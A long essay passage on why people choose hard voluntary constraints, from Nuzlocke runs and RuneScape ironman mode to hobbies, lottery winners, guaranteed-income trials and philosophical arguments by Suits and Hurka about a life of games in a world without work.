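Someone who follows Nuzlocke rules alone at home is keeping a private promise, the easiest kind of constraint to invent and to change. Brice needed nobody's permission for her fourth rule, and a player can decide not to count an accidental death. Private promises should also be the best evidence of the lusory attitude, but researchers mostly know about the runs that players chose to publicise, and those players may have wanted an audience all along. According to the essay in First Person Scholar, players ultimately take on such constraints for "bragging rights", but naming a Pokémon is nothing to brag about, so that motive doesn't easily explain the nickname rule.

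Proof lets strangers compare what they have done. Nuzlocke players keep journals, and speedrunners usually publish videos for others to check. Harrington (2020), in *Workshops of Our Own*, argues that players design, record and share ways of playing, and compares these with the formal constraints of the Oulipo, a group of experimental writers. Players do this partly to enrich other people's play. They give up some freedom, because a rule that strangers will check has to be the same for everyone.

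A speedrun may last less than an hour, so people can check it by watching, but nobody will watch 2,000 hours of play to confirm that someone never traded. Software lets strangers trust the player's claim at a glance. It can also stop other people from breaking the rule on the player's behalf, for instance by dropping a sword at the character's feet.

Software also makes it practical for a team to cut itself off from everyone else's economy. In Tampere University's *Co-operative Absent-mindedness*, a researcher describes starting group ironman with two friends on the day it opened. The researcher mined and smithed, one friend cut wood, and the other fished and cooked. When the researcher needed a better axe, available only in a guild that would have taken days to get into, a friend who already had access bought it with the researcher's gold. An ordinary player could have bought the axe from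 a stranger on the central market. Each of the three played for more than 100 hours in two weeks, mostly while chatting about other things.

### How many players choose them

Nobody can count Nuzlocke runs, because the games don't track them. For ironman mode, the best figure comes from a 2021 vote on whether to add a group version. RuneScape Guides' *Group Ironman Poll Summary Blog*, a copy of a post by the game's developers, reports that ironmen made up about 27 per cent of 141,510 voters, or roughly 38,000, though one person can have several accounts. The poll presumably attracted more ironmen than usual because it was about their own mode, so their share of all players was probably smaller.

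Many people who weren't ironmen supported the new mode. About 79 per cent of all votes were in favour, and even if every ironman voted yes, at least 71 per cent of the other voters must have too. The first ironman modes had passed with 76.3 per cent, before there were any official ironmen. Some of these voters may have wanted to try the mode, while others may just have seen no harm in it. Unlike the later RuneScape vote on bought progress, this one took nothing away from people who preferred to play as before.

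Old School RuneScape has set several records for the number of people online at once, but these don't measure demand for ironman mode. PC Gamer's *Old School Runescape had 157,445 concurrent players at the weekend* reports a record from 2020, during a temporary league in which everyone started again with an ironman restricted to one region. The record doesn't show how many people came for the ironman rules, because the league also offered new tasks and a fresh start, and the permanent game stayed open.

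The record reached 240,000 in August 2025. In GamesRadar+'s *An anti-FOMO approach would be unthinkable for most MMOs*, the design director, Kieren Charles, credited the game's success to protecting what players have already earned and not pressing them to log in every day. New boots, for example, may require an older pair as an ingredient, so the monster that drops the old pair is still worth fighting. The record also came after a large update and an influx of World of Warcraft players. Ironman mode was nearly eleven years old by then, so it probably didn't cause the sudden rise. Charles later estimated that the game had more than a million subscribers, according to PC Gamer's *Old School RuneScape began when a dev 'found the 2007 server'*.

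Hard games can sell in large numbers. Elden Ring, in which players die again and again while learning to beat each enemy, had sold 30 million copies by April 2025, though some buyers may have wanted it for the scenery rather than the difficulty.

### Whether people like effort

Psychologists study a similar puzzle outside games. People and other animals usually choose the easier of two ways to get the same reward, yet people climb mountains and value furniture more if they assembled it themselves. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) reviews evidence that effort is both something people tend to avoid and a source of value. It defines effort as how intensely someone works, not how difficult the task is.

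They expressed the expected value of an amount of effort as

EV = Σ Pr(outcome | effort) × Value(outcome) + Value(effort)

The first part adds up the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given the effort. The second part is the reward of the effort itself minus its cost. Effort can therefore make the outcome worth more, by w × effort × Value(outcome), where w is the weight a person gives to having worked for something. It can also be rewarding whatever the outcome.

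Suppose an ironman spends an evening hunting for boots worth 10 units, with a 50 per cent chance of finding them. The evening takes 4 units of effort. Leaving out the cost of effort, the hunt would ordinarily be worth 5. If effort makes the boots more valuable and w is 0.2, they are worth 10 + 0.2 × 4 × 10 = 18, and the hunt is worth 9. If the player instead gets 4 units of enjoyment from the effort itself, the hunt is also worth 9. But if the chance of finding the boots falls to 10 per cent, the hunt is worth 1.8 in the first case and 5 in the second, so a player who enjoys the effort has more reason to carry on.

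Inzlicht and colleagues found more evidence that people value things more when they have worked for them than that people value effort itself. When people value a result for the work behind it, that work also makes a bad result feel worse, which may be why a hardcore ironman's death hurts so much.

Effort itself may not be pleasant. David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024), in *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, combined 170 studies with 4,670 participants that used the same questionnaire about demanding tasks. People felt worse when a task took more mental effort. This held across many kinds of tasks and groups of people, though somewhat less strongly in Asia. The researchers concluded that mental effort is inherently unpleasant. Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, replied that the question about effort measured how difficult the task was, and that it was unclear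 whether any participants had started the activity themselves.

The second objection matters more for games. How people feel about testing equipment for a researcher is fairly weak evidence of how they feel during a Nuzlocke run they chose for themselves. But the finding is a good reason not to assume that players enjoy every minute of a hard game just because they chose it.

Studies that let people choose a task have mixed results. In two experiments reported in *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, people strongly preferred the easier task overall. Some occasionally chose the harder one, especially when the possible reward went up. Whether they did so also depended on how much the harder task slowed them down. A rule that looks hard to an observer may therefore take the player little extra time or effort.

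In *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models*, a quarter of the participants kept sorting numbers even when it earned them no extra money. Some said they found it interesting, didn't want to sit doing nothing, or wanted to stay in practice. They may also have wanted to impress the experimenter. Those who sorted numbers to avoid sitting idle were solving a problem close to the one Keynes worried about.

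People may also learn to like effort. Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues (2025), in *The pleasure of effort*, studied 194 people, some of whom first did a task in which more effort brought more reward. This training increased activity in a muscle used for smiling just after they made an effort in a later, unrewarded task. If people like effort because they have been paid or praised for it, the liking might fade in those who grow up without needing to work. That would support Dibbell's suggestion that people have learned to need scarcity. However, the experiment was short and did not test the effects of a whole childhood.

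In *Why a work challenge is a good thing*, Campbell, Chung and Inzlicht report from preliminary research that harder tasks can also feel more meaningful, up to a point. Castronova's formula has a similar hump, but for satisfaction rather than meaning.

Dark Souls and Elden Ring give their players far more frustration than a short experiment could. Fan (2026), in *Why Do We Suffer for Fun?*, cites a study of 95 Dark Souls III players by Petralito and colleagues. The players' experiences of achievement nearly always involved difficulty and failure, but they still rated these experiences as very enjoyable. Players who had quit in frustration would have had little achievement to describe, so the findings may not reflect their experience.

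Castronova's formula can partly explain this if practice changes the challenge that suits a player. With a reward of 10, a = 1 and b = 0.5, a beginner whose ideal challenge is 5 gets a satisfaction of 10 − 0.5 × 4² = 2 from a fight with a challenge of 9. Once practice has raised the ideal to 9, the same fight gives 10. On this account, the early evenings are worth putting up with for the sake of the later ones. Fan goes further and argues that players come to see their frustration as a sign of future growth, so the early evenings feel worthwhile too.

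This works only if the difficulty is fair, which means that players can see an attack coming and learn from their mistakes, and that the rules stay the same. Fan also thinks other players help give the struggle meaning, and mentions an online discussion of Elden Ring with 2,363 comments. The theory may apply best to what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls striving players, who value the struggle more than finishing. The theory combines other people's research, and nobody has yet tested whether its parts reinforce one another as Fan suggests.

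### Why choose the harder rules

The psychology explains how effort could be worth having, but not why a player would choose one rule over another. The main explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Mastery | Players prefer rules that demand skill to rules that only take longer |
| Novelty | Interest fades after a run or two, and an easier new rule would do as well |
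| Earned status | Fewer people choose the rules if nobody else can see them |
| Story and attachment | Players keep rules that add meaning but no difficulty |
| Escape from the market | The rules appeal less in games where players already use what they find |

The wish to escape the market fits ironman mode well. Suppose a monster drops a pair of boots once in 20 hours on average, and the boots sell for 5 million gold. A player who can earn a million an hour elsewhere can buy them after five hours without fighting the monster. An ironman needs four times as long on average, but has a reason to fight the monster and can wear what it drops. Escaping the market doesn't explain the ultimate version, though, because giving up a bank doesn't take a player any further from the market. It also doesn't explain why an official mode was needed when purists could already refuse to trade.

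Status explains both points better. The badge and rankings make the refusal visible, and giving up the bank sets an ultimate ironman apart from other ironmen. However, friends in an unranked group have no ranking, so a ranking can't be what every ironman wants. It would help to know how many players choose unranked groups over ranked ones, although some may have joined an unranked group just to play with a friend.

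Mastery explains speedruns and Dark Souls better than it explains much of ironman play. The researcher at Tampere University found group ironman very relaxing, and the friends watched videos or played other games on a second screen while their characters worked. Much of what the mode adds is extra playing time. A hundred hours of absent-minded clicking takes little effort in the sense that Inzlicht and colleagues use, so the effort paradox may not apply to these players. The friends enjoyed sharing what each had earned, which suggests that company was a large part of the appeal.

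The strongest evidence that players want story and attachment is the nickname rule, which doesn't change the difficulty or earn players status. Novelty could explain why so many players came for the league in 2020, and it may explain many first attempts at any of these challenges, but it doesn't explain well why someone would spend years on the same ironman account.

Research on effort may explain why software helps players keep to harder rules. People are less willing to take part in a gruelling charity event when there is an obvious, effortless way to raise money for the same cause. Inzlicht and colleagues conclude that effort feels meaningless next to an easy alternative. A purist could always use the market with a few clicks, while an ironman has to apply to leave the mode and wait a week. But Nuzlocke players can heal a "dead" Pokémon at any time and many still give it up, so an easy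 alternative doesn't make the effort feel meaningless for everyone.

Jagex could separate some of these motives by experiment. It could randomly offer each new player one of two versions of the ironman rules, one with the usual badge and ranking and one that only the player knows about. If far fewer people accepted the hidden version or kept to it for a year, status would be an important part of the attraction. A third group could get a badge for playing under a new rule that made nothing harder. The experiment wouldn't show what the same people would choose if they didn't have to work.

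Players may choose hard games partly to recover from work. *Struggle as Flow* (2026), a study of players' reviews of Dark Souls and similar games, found that many reviewers called these stressful games relaxing. One had bought Sekiro, another game by the same studio, to unwind after work, and wrote that "It clears your head like nothing else." The study attributes this to difficult fights leaving no attention for anything else. People without jobs might need that relief less, or they might have other worries to forget.

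## Hobbyists, lottery winners and cash recipients outside games, 1973 to 2026

People also choose hard things to do outside games. They learn the cello, run up mountains or count birds, mostly without pay. No company sets most of these goals, which removes one of the doubts about evidence from games. But many hobbyists have jobs and may be recovering from work, as the Sekiro player was. Lottery winners, pensioners and people who receive regular cash payments come closer to having their material needs met, and researchers have followed all three groups.

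### Careers without pay

The sociologist Robert Stebbins began studying amateurs in 1973, according to *The Association Between Serious Leisure and University Students' Life Satisfaction* (Shin, You and Sohn, 2025). He spent years among amateur scientists, comedians, athletes, singers and actors. In 1982 he described what they had in common and called it serious leisure. The term covers hobbies, amateur pursuits and volunteer work that people follow with sustained effort and skill, much as they would a career.

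Stebbins gave serious leisure six qualities, which Gould, Moore and colleagues (2008), in *Development of the Serious Leisure Inventory and Measure*, describe in detail. In kayaking, they might look like this:

- **Perseverance:** the kayaker puts up with cold, fatigue and embarrassment, and goes out again after capsizing.
- **A career:** there are stages, such as a first river and a first expedition, and setbacks, such as an injury.
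- **Effort:** learning to roll the boat upright takes many attempts.
- **Durable benefits:** the skill, confidence and friendships last after the trip is over.
- **A shared ethos:** kayakers have common standards, for instance about which risks are foolish.
- **Identity:** the kayaker soon tells new acquaintances about kayaking.

Casual leisure, such as watching television, napping or chatting with friends, is pleasant straight away and takes little or no training. Serious leisure may at times be no fun at all, and its rewards often come late. Stebbins, in *Leisure Reflections, No. 62*, uses learning to be a capable museum guide as an example of perseverance and writes that some of the good feeling comes from having stuck with it. Research on effort has similarly found that people value a result more when they have worked for it.

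Stebbins also asked his interviewees to rank their rewards. They ranked personal enrichment and gratification highest and money by far the lowest. This suggests that hobbies could survive abundance, since money is the reward that would no longer matter. The evidence is limited, though, because someone who mainly wanted money would have had little reason to become an amateur singer.

Committed game players can also fit the description. Emily Messina, who studies leisure at Florida International University, held focus groups with regular players of the tabletop game Dungeons & Dragons. In Good Good Good's *New study*, she reports that they had developed characters for years, learned how magical items worked and found a sense of community. She also describes serious players of multiplayer online games, who feel part of a team and share materials, skills and knowledge to win battles, which sounds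 much like an alliance in EVE. But regular players are the ones who chose to keep playing, so we can't tell from their accounts how many others tried the game and went back to watching television.

Serious and casual leisure overlap. The three friends who played group ironman had a long-term project with stages, yet they spent much of it chatting and watching videos. Veal (2021), in *A critique of serious leisure as theory*, argues that people can do most activities with more or less seriousness, so a continuum would describe leisure better than two categories. Stebbins has moved some way towards this view. The Leisure Studies Association's *Leisure Reflections No. 68* says the six qualities are sometimes a matter of degree, and notes that beginners rarely put in as much effort as devotees.

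In 1982, when many people expected working hours in industrial countries to fall, Stebbins proposed serious leisure as a main option for those who would need new ways to use their abilities. A decade later he called it a remedy for empty leisure, which would have answered Keynes's fear of idleness. Veal points out that Stebbins's 2020 summary of his work omits this claim. By then people worried more about long hours than short ones, so hardly anyone had tried serious leisure for this purpose.

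### Putting a number on seriousness

For about 25 years, researchers mostly studied serious leisure through interviews and observation, which made it hard to compare one hobby with another. Gould and colleagues, including Stebbins, therefore built a questionnaire, the Serious Leisure Inventory and Measure. It has 72 statements covering 18 dimensions, and people rate each on a nine-point scale from "completely disagree" to "completely agree".

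The researchers gave 40 graduate students 182 statements to match to definitions, and kept the 120 that at least 80 per cent of the students matched correctly. Five experts, including Stebbins, then suggested 21 more. The researchers tested the resulting 141 on students in leisure classes and on adventure racers, trail runners and paddlers, and reduced them to 72. Yee had used factor analysis to discover groups of motives among online players, but Gould and colleagues specified their 18 dimensions in advance and found that people's answers fitted them acceptably well.

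The inventory has a flaw when used to study whether serious leisure makes people happy, because 12 of its 18 dimensions are benefits, including enjoyment, satisfaction and a better self-image. The other six cover perseverance, effort, identity, ethos and two aspects of a career. Suppose two equally dedicated kayakers both give 9 on those six. One is enjoying the hobby and gives 9 on all the benefits, while the other is having a bad year and gives 5. If a researcher averages the 18 scores, the first kayaker gets 9 and the second gets (6 × 9 + 12 × 5)/18, or about 6.3. The second kayaker looks less serious only because of the bad year, so a link between seriousness and happiness is partly built into the measure.

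People also have habits when answering questionnaires, such as agreeing with nearly everything. *Measuring Serious Leisure in Chess* (Gould, Moore and colleagues, 2011) tested a 54-statement version on 348 chess players and found that bias from such habits explained a third of the variance in the answers.

### Whether serious leisure makes people happier

The largest study of hobbies and well-being is *Hobby engagement and mental wellbeing among people aged 65 years and older* (Mak, Noguchi and colleagues, 2023). It followed 93,263 people, most of whom no longer worked, in 16 countries for four to eight years. It compared each person with themselves at other times, which removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as genes or upbringing.

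Suppose Anna rates her life at 7.0 before she takes up painting and 7.2 afterwards, while Ben never has a hobby and always rates his at 5. If we compared Anna with Ben, we would attribute 2.2 points to painting, although her own rating rose by only 0.2 after she started.

Using this method, Mak and colleagues found small links between having a hobby and better health and well-being. The pooled coefficients were 0.10 for life satisfaction, 0.09 for happiness, 0.06 for self-reported health and −0.10 for depressive symptoms. They were almost the same among retired people alone. Having a hobby also predicted better well-being at the next survey, so the link isn't only because happier people take up hobbies. But the method can't rule out every other change that happens at the same time. For example, a man whose wife recovers from an illness may feel better and also have time for the garden again.

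Reading and club membership count as hobbies in this study, so it cannot show whether difficult hobbies do more good than easy ones, and very little other research can either. Veal (2016), in *The Serious Leisure Perspective and the Experience of Leisure*, complains that researchers have rarely studied casual leisure for comparison, which leaves the supposed advantages of serious leisure largely untested. He also mentions Stebbins's study of serious athletes, in which casual leisure contributed to their well-being by rounding out their free time.

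Shin and colleagues surveyed 480 Korean students and found that those who scored higher on serious leisure tended to have more positive emotions and thoughts, which went with greater life satisfaction. They built their short questionnaire around the six qualities of serious leisure, so it probably gave benefits less weight than the full inventory does. They also excluded students with no serious leisure, because the questions would have made no sense to them. The results can therefore compare keener hobbyists with less keen ones, but not hobbyists with people who spend their evenings watching videos.

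Personality may also explain part of the link, because the same traits may make some people both more content and more likely to specialise in a hobby. A study of birdwatchers, *Big five personality and recreation specialization are related to satisfaction with life*, found that both personality and specialisation in birdwatching were related to life satisfaction.

Experiments are better at separating the effects of leisure from those of personality. *The Importance of Leisure for Subjective Well-Being*, a review, cites a meta-analysis of experiments to support the claim that greater satisfaction with leisure makes people happier overall. In its account, satisfaction with leisure affects happiness more directly than the amount of leisure does. If so, someone satisfied with watching television could be as happy as someone satisfied with playing the cello.

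Serious leisure has drawbacks too. Stebbins recorded disappointments, dislikes and tension between people, and warned against assuming an automatic link with well-being. Psychologists distinguish harmonious passion, for an activity that people freely choose and can put down, from obsessive passion, which feels more like a compulsion. Curran, Hill and colleagues (2015) combined 94 studies of the two and found that harmonious passion went with good outcomes for the person. This finding gives little support to hobbies that people can't stop, and Shin and colleagues list overinvestment and addiction among the risks raised by recent research. A player who sets an alarm for a battle at four in the morning might have either kind of passion.

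### Lottery winners who kept working

Hobbyists usually fit their pursuits around a job. Lottery winners show what people do when a job becomes less necessary. Because lottery prizes are random, researchers can isolate the effect of the money by comparing people who had the same chance of winning.

Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues studied about 200,000 people from three Swedish lotteries in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*. In one lottery, scratch-card winners appeared on a morning television show and drew a second card that set their prize. The prizes of people who drew from the same set of cards differed only by luck. Some won monthly payments of 10,000 to 50,000 kronor for between 10 and 50 years, which is about as close as a lottery comes to a guaranteed income.

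A Swedish lottery prize of one million kronor, then worth about $140,000, reduced winners' work by 1.3 hours a week, or 4 per cent, and lowered the share of winners in work by about two percentage points. The prize equalled almost six years of disposable income for the median Swede, who had 170,000 kronor in 2000. Winners responded quickly, and their earnings stayed lower for more than ten years.

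The effects seem to have grown roughly in proportion to the prize. If that holds for a prize of five million kronor, nearly thirty years of median income, the winner would work 6.5 hours a week less, or about one working day. Winners were no more likely to change employer or occupation, and they earned less from self-employment than before, which suggests that few had been waiting for money to start a different working life.

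The American evidence is more varied. Cesarini and colleagues describe a survey in which Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote compared Massachusetts lottery players who had won large and small prizes. Players' earnings fell by about 11 per cent of their extra income, so someone who won $20,000 a year would earn about $2,200 less at work. That figure was sensitive to a few people who had won more than $2 million. A later study by Golosov and others found a larger effect, roughly half of it from people who stopped working altogether.

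None of these figures show what winners did with their free time. The Swedish researchers used tax records and employers' reports, neither of which would show whether a winner spent an hour practicing the cello or resting.

### A thousand dollars a month

A large American trial did record how people spent their time. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) studied 3,000 low-income people in Illinois and Texas, aged 21 to 40 when they joined. A randomly chosen 1,000 received $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions, and the others received $50 a month. Average household income had been about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by around 40 per cent.

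The researchers asked participants to record their day in 15-minute blocks in a phone app diary, on one random weekday and one random weekend day each month. This is more reliable than asking people how many hours they spent exercising last month, since few remember and many are inclined to overstate it.

People who received $1,000 worked about 1.4 hours a week less than the others, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. They spent most of the extra time on leisure, and slightly more time driving and dealing with money. They did not spend measurably more time on exercise, childcare or self-improvement, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even small average changes. Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but hardly any more of them started one. Of those who did, some printed T-shirts or bought a vending machine for their block of flats.

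Recipients did not appear to use the money to take up new hobbies, but few of them may have had more time for one. The average fall in working time, 1.4 hours a week, is only 12 minutes a day, and it was unevenly spread. According to the revised results from September 2025, the payments reduced the share of people in work by 3.9 percentage points, compared with 2.0 in the trial's first *NBER Working Paper*. If about four people in every hundred gave up a 40-hour job, that alone would lower the average by nearly 1.6 hours. On that assumption, most recipients gained no free time, and a few gained 40 hours a week.

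The average is a poor guide to what a few recipients did. If one recipient in a hundred left a job and spent 20 hours a week writing a novel, average time on self-improvement would rise by only 12 minutes a week. The trial is good evidence that demanding pursuits didn't become common, but it could have missed a change this rare.

The participants also had a lot to deal with. *Pathways to Work*, a US government review of employment research, reports that 57 per cent were parents, 42 per cent were unemployed and 32 per cent had a disability. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that single parents who received the money worked 2.8 fewer hours a week than those who did not. A single mother who gives up an evening shift and watches television after the children are in bed may be getting her first rest in months.

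Recipients also knew the payments would stop, and they did more to look for work in the final year. They saved very little of the money, so they would need wages again as soon as the payments ended. Three years is long enough to become a decent kayaker, but quitting a job to do it would have been risky.

Recipients were happier in the first year, but by the second the difference had mostly gone. Vivalt and colleagues think people got used to the money, although they mention research on lottery winners that found lasting gains. Free time spent mainly on casual leisure may also do less for people in the long run, as Stebbins would expect. The trial can't settle this, since most recipients gained so little time.

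### What retirement can show

Retired people have far more free time than anyone in the cash trial, and a pension usually lasts for life, so they offer a better test of Keynes's fear. La Rue et al., in a meta-analysis of how people adjust to retirement, report that most find it a positive change, though as many as a third find it difficult. Money, health, marriage, social life and the way a person left work all help predict how well they adjust. Those who struggle may therefore lack money or a spouse as well as a purpose.

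Mak and colleagues found that 96 per cent of people over 65 in Denmark had a hobby, compared with 78 per cent in England, 56 per cent in the United States and 51 per cent in Spain. Hobbies were more common in richer countries (a correlation of 0.49) and less common in countries with more unequal incomes (−0.63). I wouldn't put much weight on either correlation, because the study covered only 16 countries and the surveys asked about hobbies in different ways. Still, both fit the idea that more people take up hobbies when more people are free from need.

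But the surveys did not measure how much time people spent on their hobbies, so a Dane who only did the crossword on Sundays would count as having one. Older people can also do less with their freedom than a healthy 30-year-old could. In nearly every country in the study, more than 60 per cent of participants had a long-standing illness, and in the United States 94 per cent did.

### Games and young men's work

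One worry is that games are attractive enough to draw younger people away from work they still need. The economists Mark Aguiar, Mark Bils, Kerwin Charles and Erik Hurst made this argument in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (2021). American men aged 21 to 30 had cut their working hours by more than older men since about 2000, and had moved much of their leisure time to games and other recreational computing.

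Men who lose their jobs will play more games, so the economists had to separate the effect of better games from that of extra free time. They first estimated how much young men's gaming usually rises when they have more leisure. It rises more than proportionally, so they called gaming a "leisure luxury". Gaming had risen even more than the extra leisure would explain, and they attributed the excess to improvements in the games. They calculated that these improvements would reduce young men's working hours by 1.5 to 3 per cent, or 36 to 72 minutes in a 40-hour week.

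The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of the usual response. If men who have been out of work for a year play far more than men who have a free weekend, weak demand for their labour could produce some of the excess. Worse jobs could also make staying at home more appealing, even if games had never improved. The effect is modest, and games explain at most part of the fall in hours.

Many young men without work lived with parents or other relatives, so somebody else covered their rent and food. In that respect they were a little like characters in EVE. Some may have spent their days playing casually and others playing in a way as demanding as a job, but a time diary that records three hours of gaming doesn't distinguish a guild leader from someone passing the time.

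### How many take up something demanding

The most widely quoted figure is Stebbins's estimate, cited by Veal, that casual leisure makes up about 80 per cent of all leisure. This is a share of hours, so it doesn't show how many people have a demanding hobby. If 100 people each have 30 hours of leisure a week and a fifth of the total is serious, all of them might spend six hours a week on a demanding hobby, or 20 of them might spend all 30 hours on one while the other 80 have none. The same figure is therefore consistent with nearly everyone wanting a small amount of challenge and with most people wanting none.

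Other evidence also suggests that rest and entertainment take up most free time. *Leisure and meaning in life* reports that people on average spend more leisure time watching television than doing anything else, though few find it meaningful. The same review describes amateur archaeologists and astronomers whose hobby had replaced work as the most meaningful part of their lives, apart from family and friends. People with such a hobby can still spend more of their free time watching television.

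My best guess is that if people were freed from work, a minority would build their lives around something difficult, many more would have a modest hobby, and nearly everyone would spend most of the extra time resting, watching things and seeing friends. I'm fairly confident about how most of the extra time would be spent, but much less so about the size of the minority, because nobody has followed a large group of people after they were freed from work and counted how many took up something difficult. Players of EVE or ironman mode clearly don't spend their time the way most people do, but they may be typical of that minority.

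This guess applies only to partial relief from need, which took a different form in each group. Chief executives have money but little time, and *Grace Under Pressure* describes how some of them use serious leisure to cope with the demands of the job. Cash recipients had slightly more money for a limited period, while pensioners have time but often poor health. Swedish lottery winners came closest to having both money and health, and most kept working, perhaps because their friends were at work and a job still gave them standing. If nobody had to work, those friends would be free during the day and a job might no longer bring standing.

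Skills also take years to learn. Someone who stops work at 60 with no hobby has to start by doing something badly, and may reasonably prefer to watch television. A person who had never needed a job could have taken up the cello at eight and kept playing, or could have soon given it up because nothing depended on learning to persevere.

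## Philosophers on a life of games, 1978 to 2026

Someone who never needed a job might practice the cello for years in a world where machines can play any piece perfectly on request. The practice would give nobody music they couldn't already have, and philosophers disagree about whether it would still be worth doing. People's choices can't settle this, because people sometimes choose things that are bad for them. Evidence from player economies can only test the arguments' factual assumptions, such as whether people get bored without obstacles.

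When a cellist plays, three things might have worth. The music is an outcome, playing it through skill is an achievement, and the pleasure of playing is an experience. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined two machines that separate these, and Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits’ Utopia of Gameplay*, compares them with the machines in Suits's book. The result machine brings about any result that its user could have produced. The experience machine makes people believe they are doing whatever they like while they float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. The result machine would give the cellist the music, and the experience machine would give the feeling of playing it, but the cellist would not have played anything with either machine.

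### Suits and the end of useful work

At the end of *The Grasshopper*, Suits imagined a Utopia in which everyone has something like a result machine. People control automated machines by telepathy, nobody has any psychological troubles, and there is nothing left to find out. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Useful activities are worth doing only for their results.
2. In Utopia, people can have all those results without effort.
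3. Life is not worth living without some effort.
4. Games still call for effort, because players accept obstacles they don't have to face.
5. A life of games is therefore the ideal of existence.

The first premise rests on Suits's account of prudence, which The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) quotes. Prudent people give up something good only when they must to get something better, and they try to reduce such sacrifices to zero. Suits compared this with preventive medicine, which would ideally become unnecessary.

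Suits applied the argument to much more than paid work. Research loses its point once every question has an answer. He took "working at" a marriage to mean tolerating each other's shortcomings and helping with them, and his utopians have no shortcomings. They can presumably still love each other, but love no longer takes any effort. He thought government and art would disappear too. So would morality, since nobody could be wronged, though he later allowed that something like sportsmanship might remain. Utopians who wanted something to do could take up the old jobs as games. One of them builds houses by carpentry instead of wishing for them, because carpentry takes more skill.

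The Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka accepts Suits's definition of a game but not this conclusion. In the New Statesman he named pleasure, understanding and love as other human goods. Someone who understands why stars shine has something valuable even if astronomers have nothing left to discover. Suits could reply that he was asking how people would spend their days, and that they couldn't spend them discovering things everyone already knows. That is fair, but games could be the main occupation in Utopia without being the best thing in it.

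Evidence from games bears most directly on the third premise. Suits described an "Alexandrian condition", the despair of Alexander the Great when he had no more worlds to conquer, and predicted that utopians without games would die or go mad from boredom. Simpson had the impression that players left the Ultima Online worlds that were flooded with copied gold, which fits a mild version of that prediction. But roughly half of Habitat's users did very little there. They may have been resting from effort elsewhere, so their inactivity neither refutes nor supports Suits's prediction.

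Utopia would still have an economy of sorts. Yorke points out that the only scarce things would be those made scarce by the rules of games, such as pieces, positions on a board and wins. Player economies rely on the same artificial scarcity. Cheating would be the only kind of theft left, and Suits thought that spoilsports, who care about neither the rules nor the goal, would be worse than cheats. Yorke adds that wins might stop being scarce if utopians lived for ever, since someone who won a quarter of an endless series of games would win infinitely often. But only one person could be this year's champion, so Hirsch's competition for rank could continue.

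### Knowing that it is only a game

Suits ended the book by doubting that people could live like this. In a passage that Mitchell quotes, the utopians come to feel that if their lives are merely games, they are "scarcely worth living". They persuade themselves that houses made by people are more valuable than houses made by computers, then outlaw the computers. Eventually they see carpentry and science as vitally necessary, and games become pastimes again. By then the utopians are only half deluded, since people do have to build the houses once the computers are gone, even though the ban itself was unnecessary.

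Suits had argued in 1970 that people can play a game without knowing it. His example was J.B. Lovegold, a businessman who realises that he has spent over a year keeping a weaker competitor in business because he enjoys competing. Lovegold takes the discovery cheerfully, perhaps partly because he has been making money all along.

EVE's miners know that the operator could create all their ore in a moment, and they mine it anyway. People can therefore care about a goal they know is unnecessary, at least for an evening. This doesn't show whether they could do so all their lives, because a miner may also feel needed at work or by a child. Nobody has lived a whole life of games, so player economies can't test Suits's doubt about such a life.

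Yorke thinks we can't judge a life of games, because we don't know what the games would be. Suits urged people to start inventing them now but described none. In Yorke's reading, the conditions of Utopia rule out boxing because it injures people, Diplomacy because its players lie, and snakes and ladders because it is pure chance. They also rule out chess, because people with endless time would exhaust it.

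The Irish philosopher John Danaher answered these points on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, in 2018. Perfect medicine could heal the boxers, and deceiving someone in Diplomacy isn't lying, because players don't expect the truth. A game that becomes boring after ten years can still be one of a long series. Danaher had always imagined the utopians doing much of what people do today, but for fun. He was more worried that people turn wants into needs. Once they have food and shelter, they might pursue status just as urgently, and then they would be working again.

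### What a button would take away

Hurka had offered his own account of why games are good in *Games and the Good* (2006), a pair of papers by him and John Tasioulas. He argued that difficult activities are good in themselves. Building a successful business is an achievement and tying a shoelace, for most people, is not, largely because the business is more difficult. He also drew on Nozick's experience machine, whose users may believe they are climbing Everest but never achieve any of their goals. Hurka thought this was a large part of what is wrong with their lives.

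He proposed a deliberately artificial way to measure achievement. Each goal that a person achieves counts as one unit, plus one more for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Take a simplified EVE ship that a player builds from a hull and an engine, each made from two batches of minerals that the player mined. The four batches count 1 each. The hull and the engine count 3 each, because each needed two batches, and the ship counts 7, because it needed all six other things:

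4 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 7 = 17

Seven unconnected goals would count for only 7 units. If the player fails at the last step, the ship's 7 units are lost and 10 remain. A ship obtained with a single click would count for 1 unit, though it would fly just as well.

Hurka allowed for refinements, such as giving little value to achievements that repeat the same task. That would count against the Ultima Online tailor who made ten thousand identical shirts, however long they took. He saw a second good in games, the love of difficulty for its own sake. Someone who hunts monsters in EverQuest only to sell the platinum for dollars may achieve something difficult but misses this good.

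Hurka nevertheless ranked games below equally difficult work with a valuable result:

1. Achieving something difficult is good, even if the goal is trivial.
2. It is better still if the goal is valuable and the effort brings it about.
3. The goal of a game, such as a ball in a hole, is trivial.
4. Success in a game is therefore worth less than equally difficult success at something that matters.

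Hurka argued that winning a top chess tournament is less admirable than freeing a country from oppression, so Suits's utopians miss something. They can go through the procedures of farming or medicine, but if a button could produce the food and cure the diseases, their work lacks the extra value of actually feeding or curing people. Hurka still thought Utopia could be better on balance than a world with hunger and disease, just as the best possible world would have no room for compassion, because nobody in it would be in pain.

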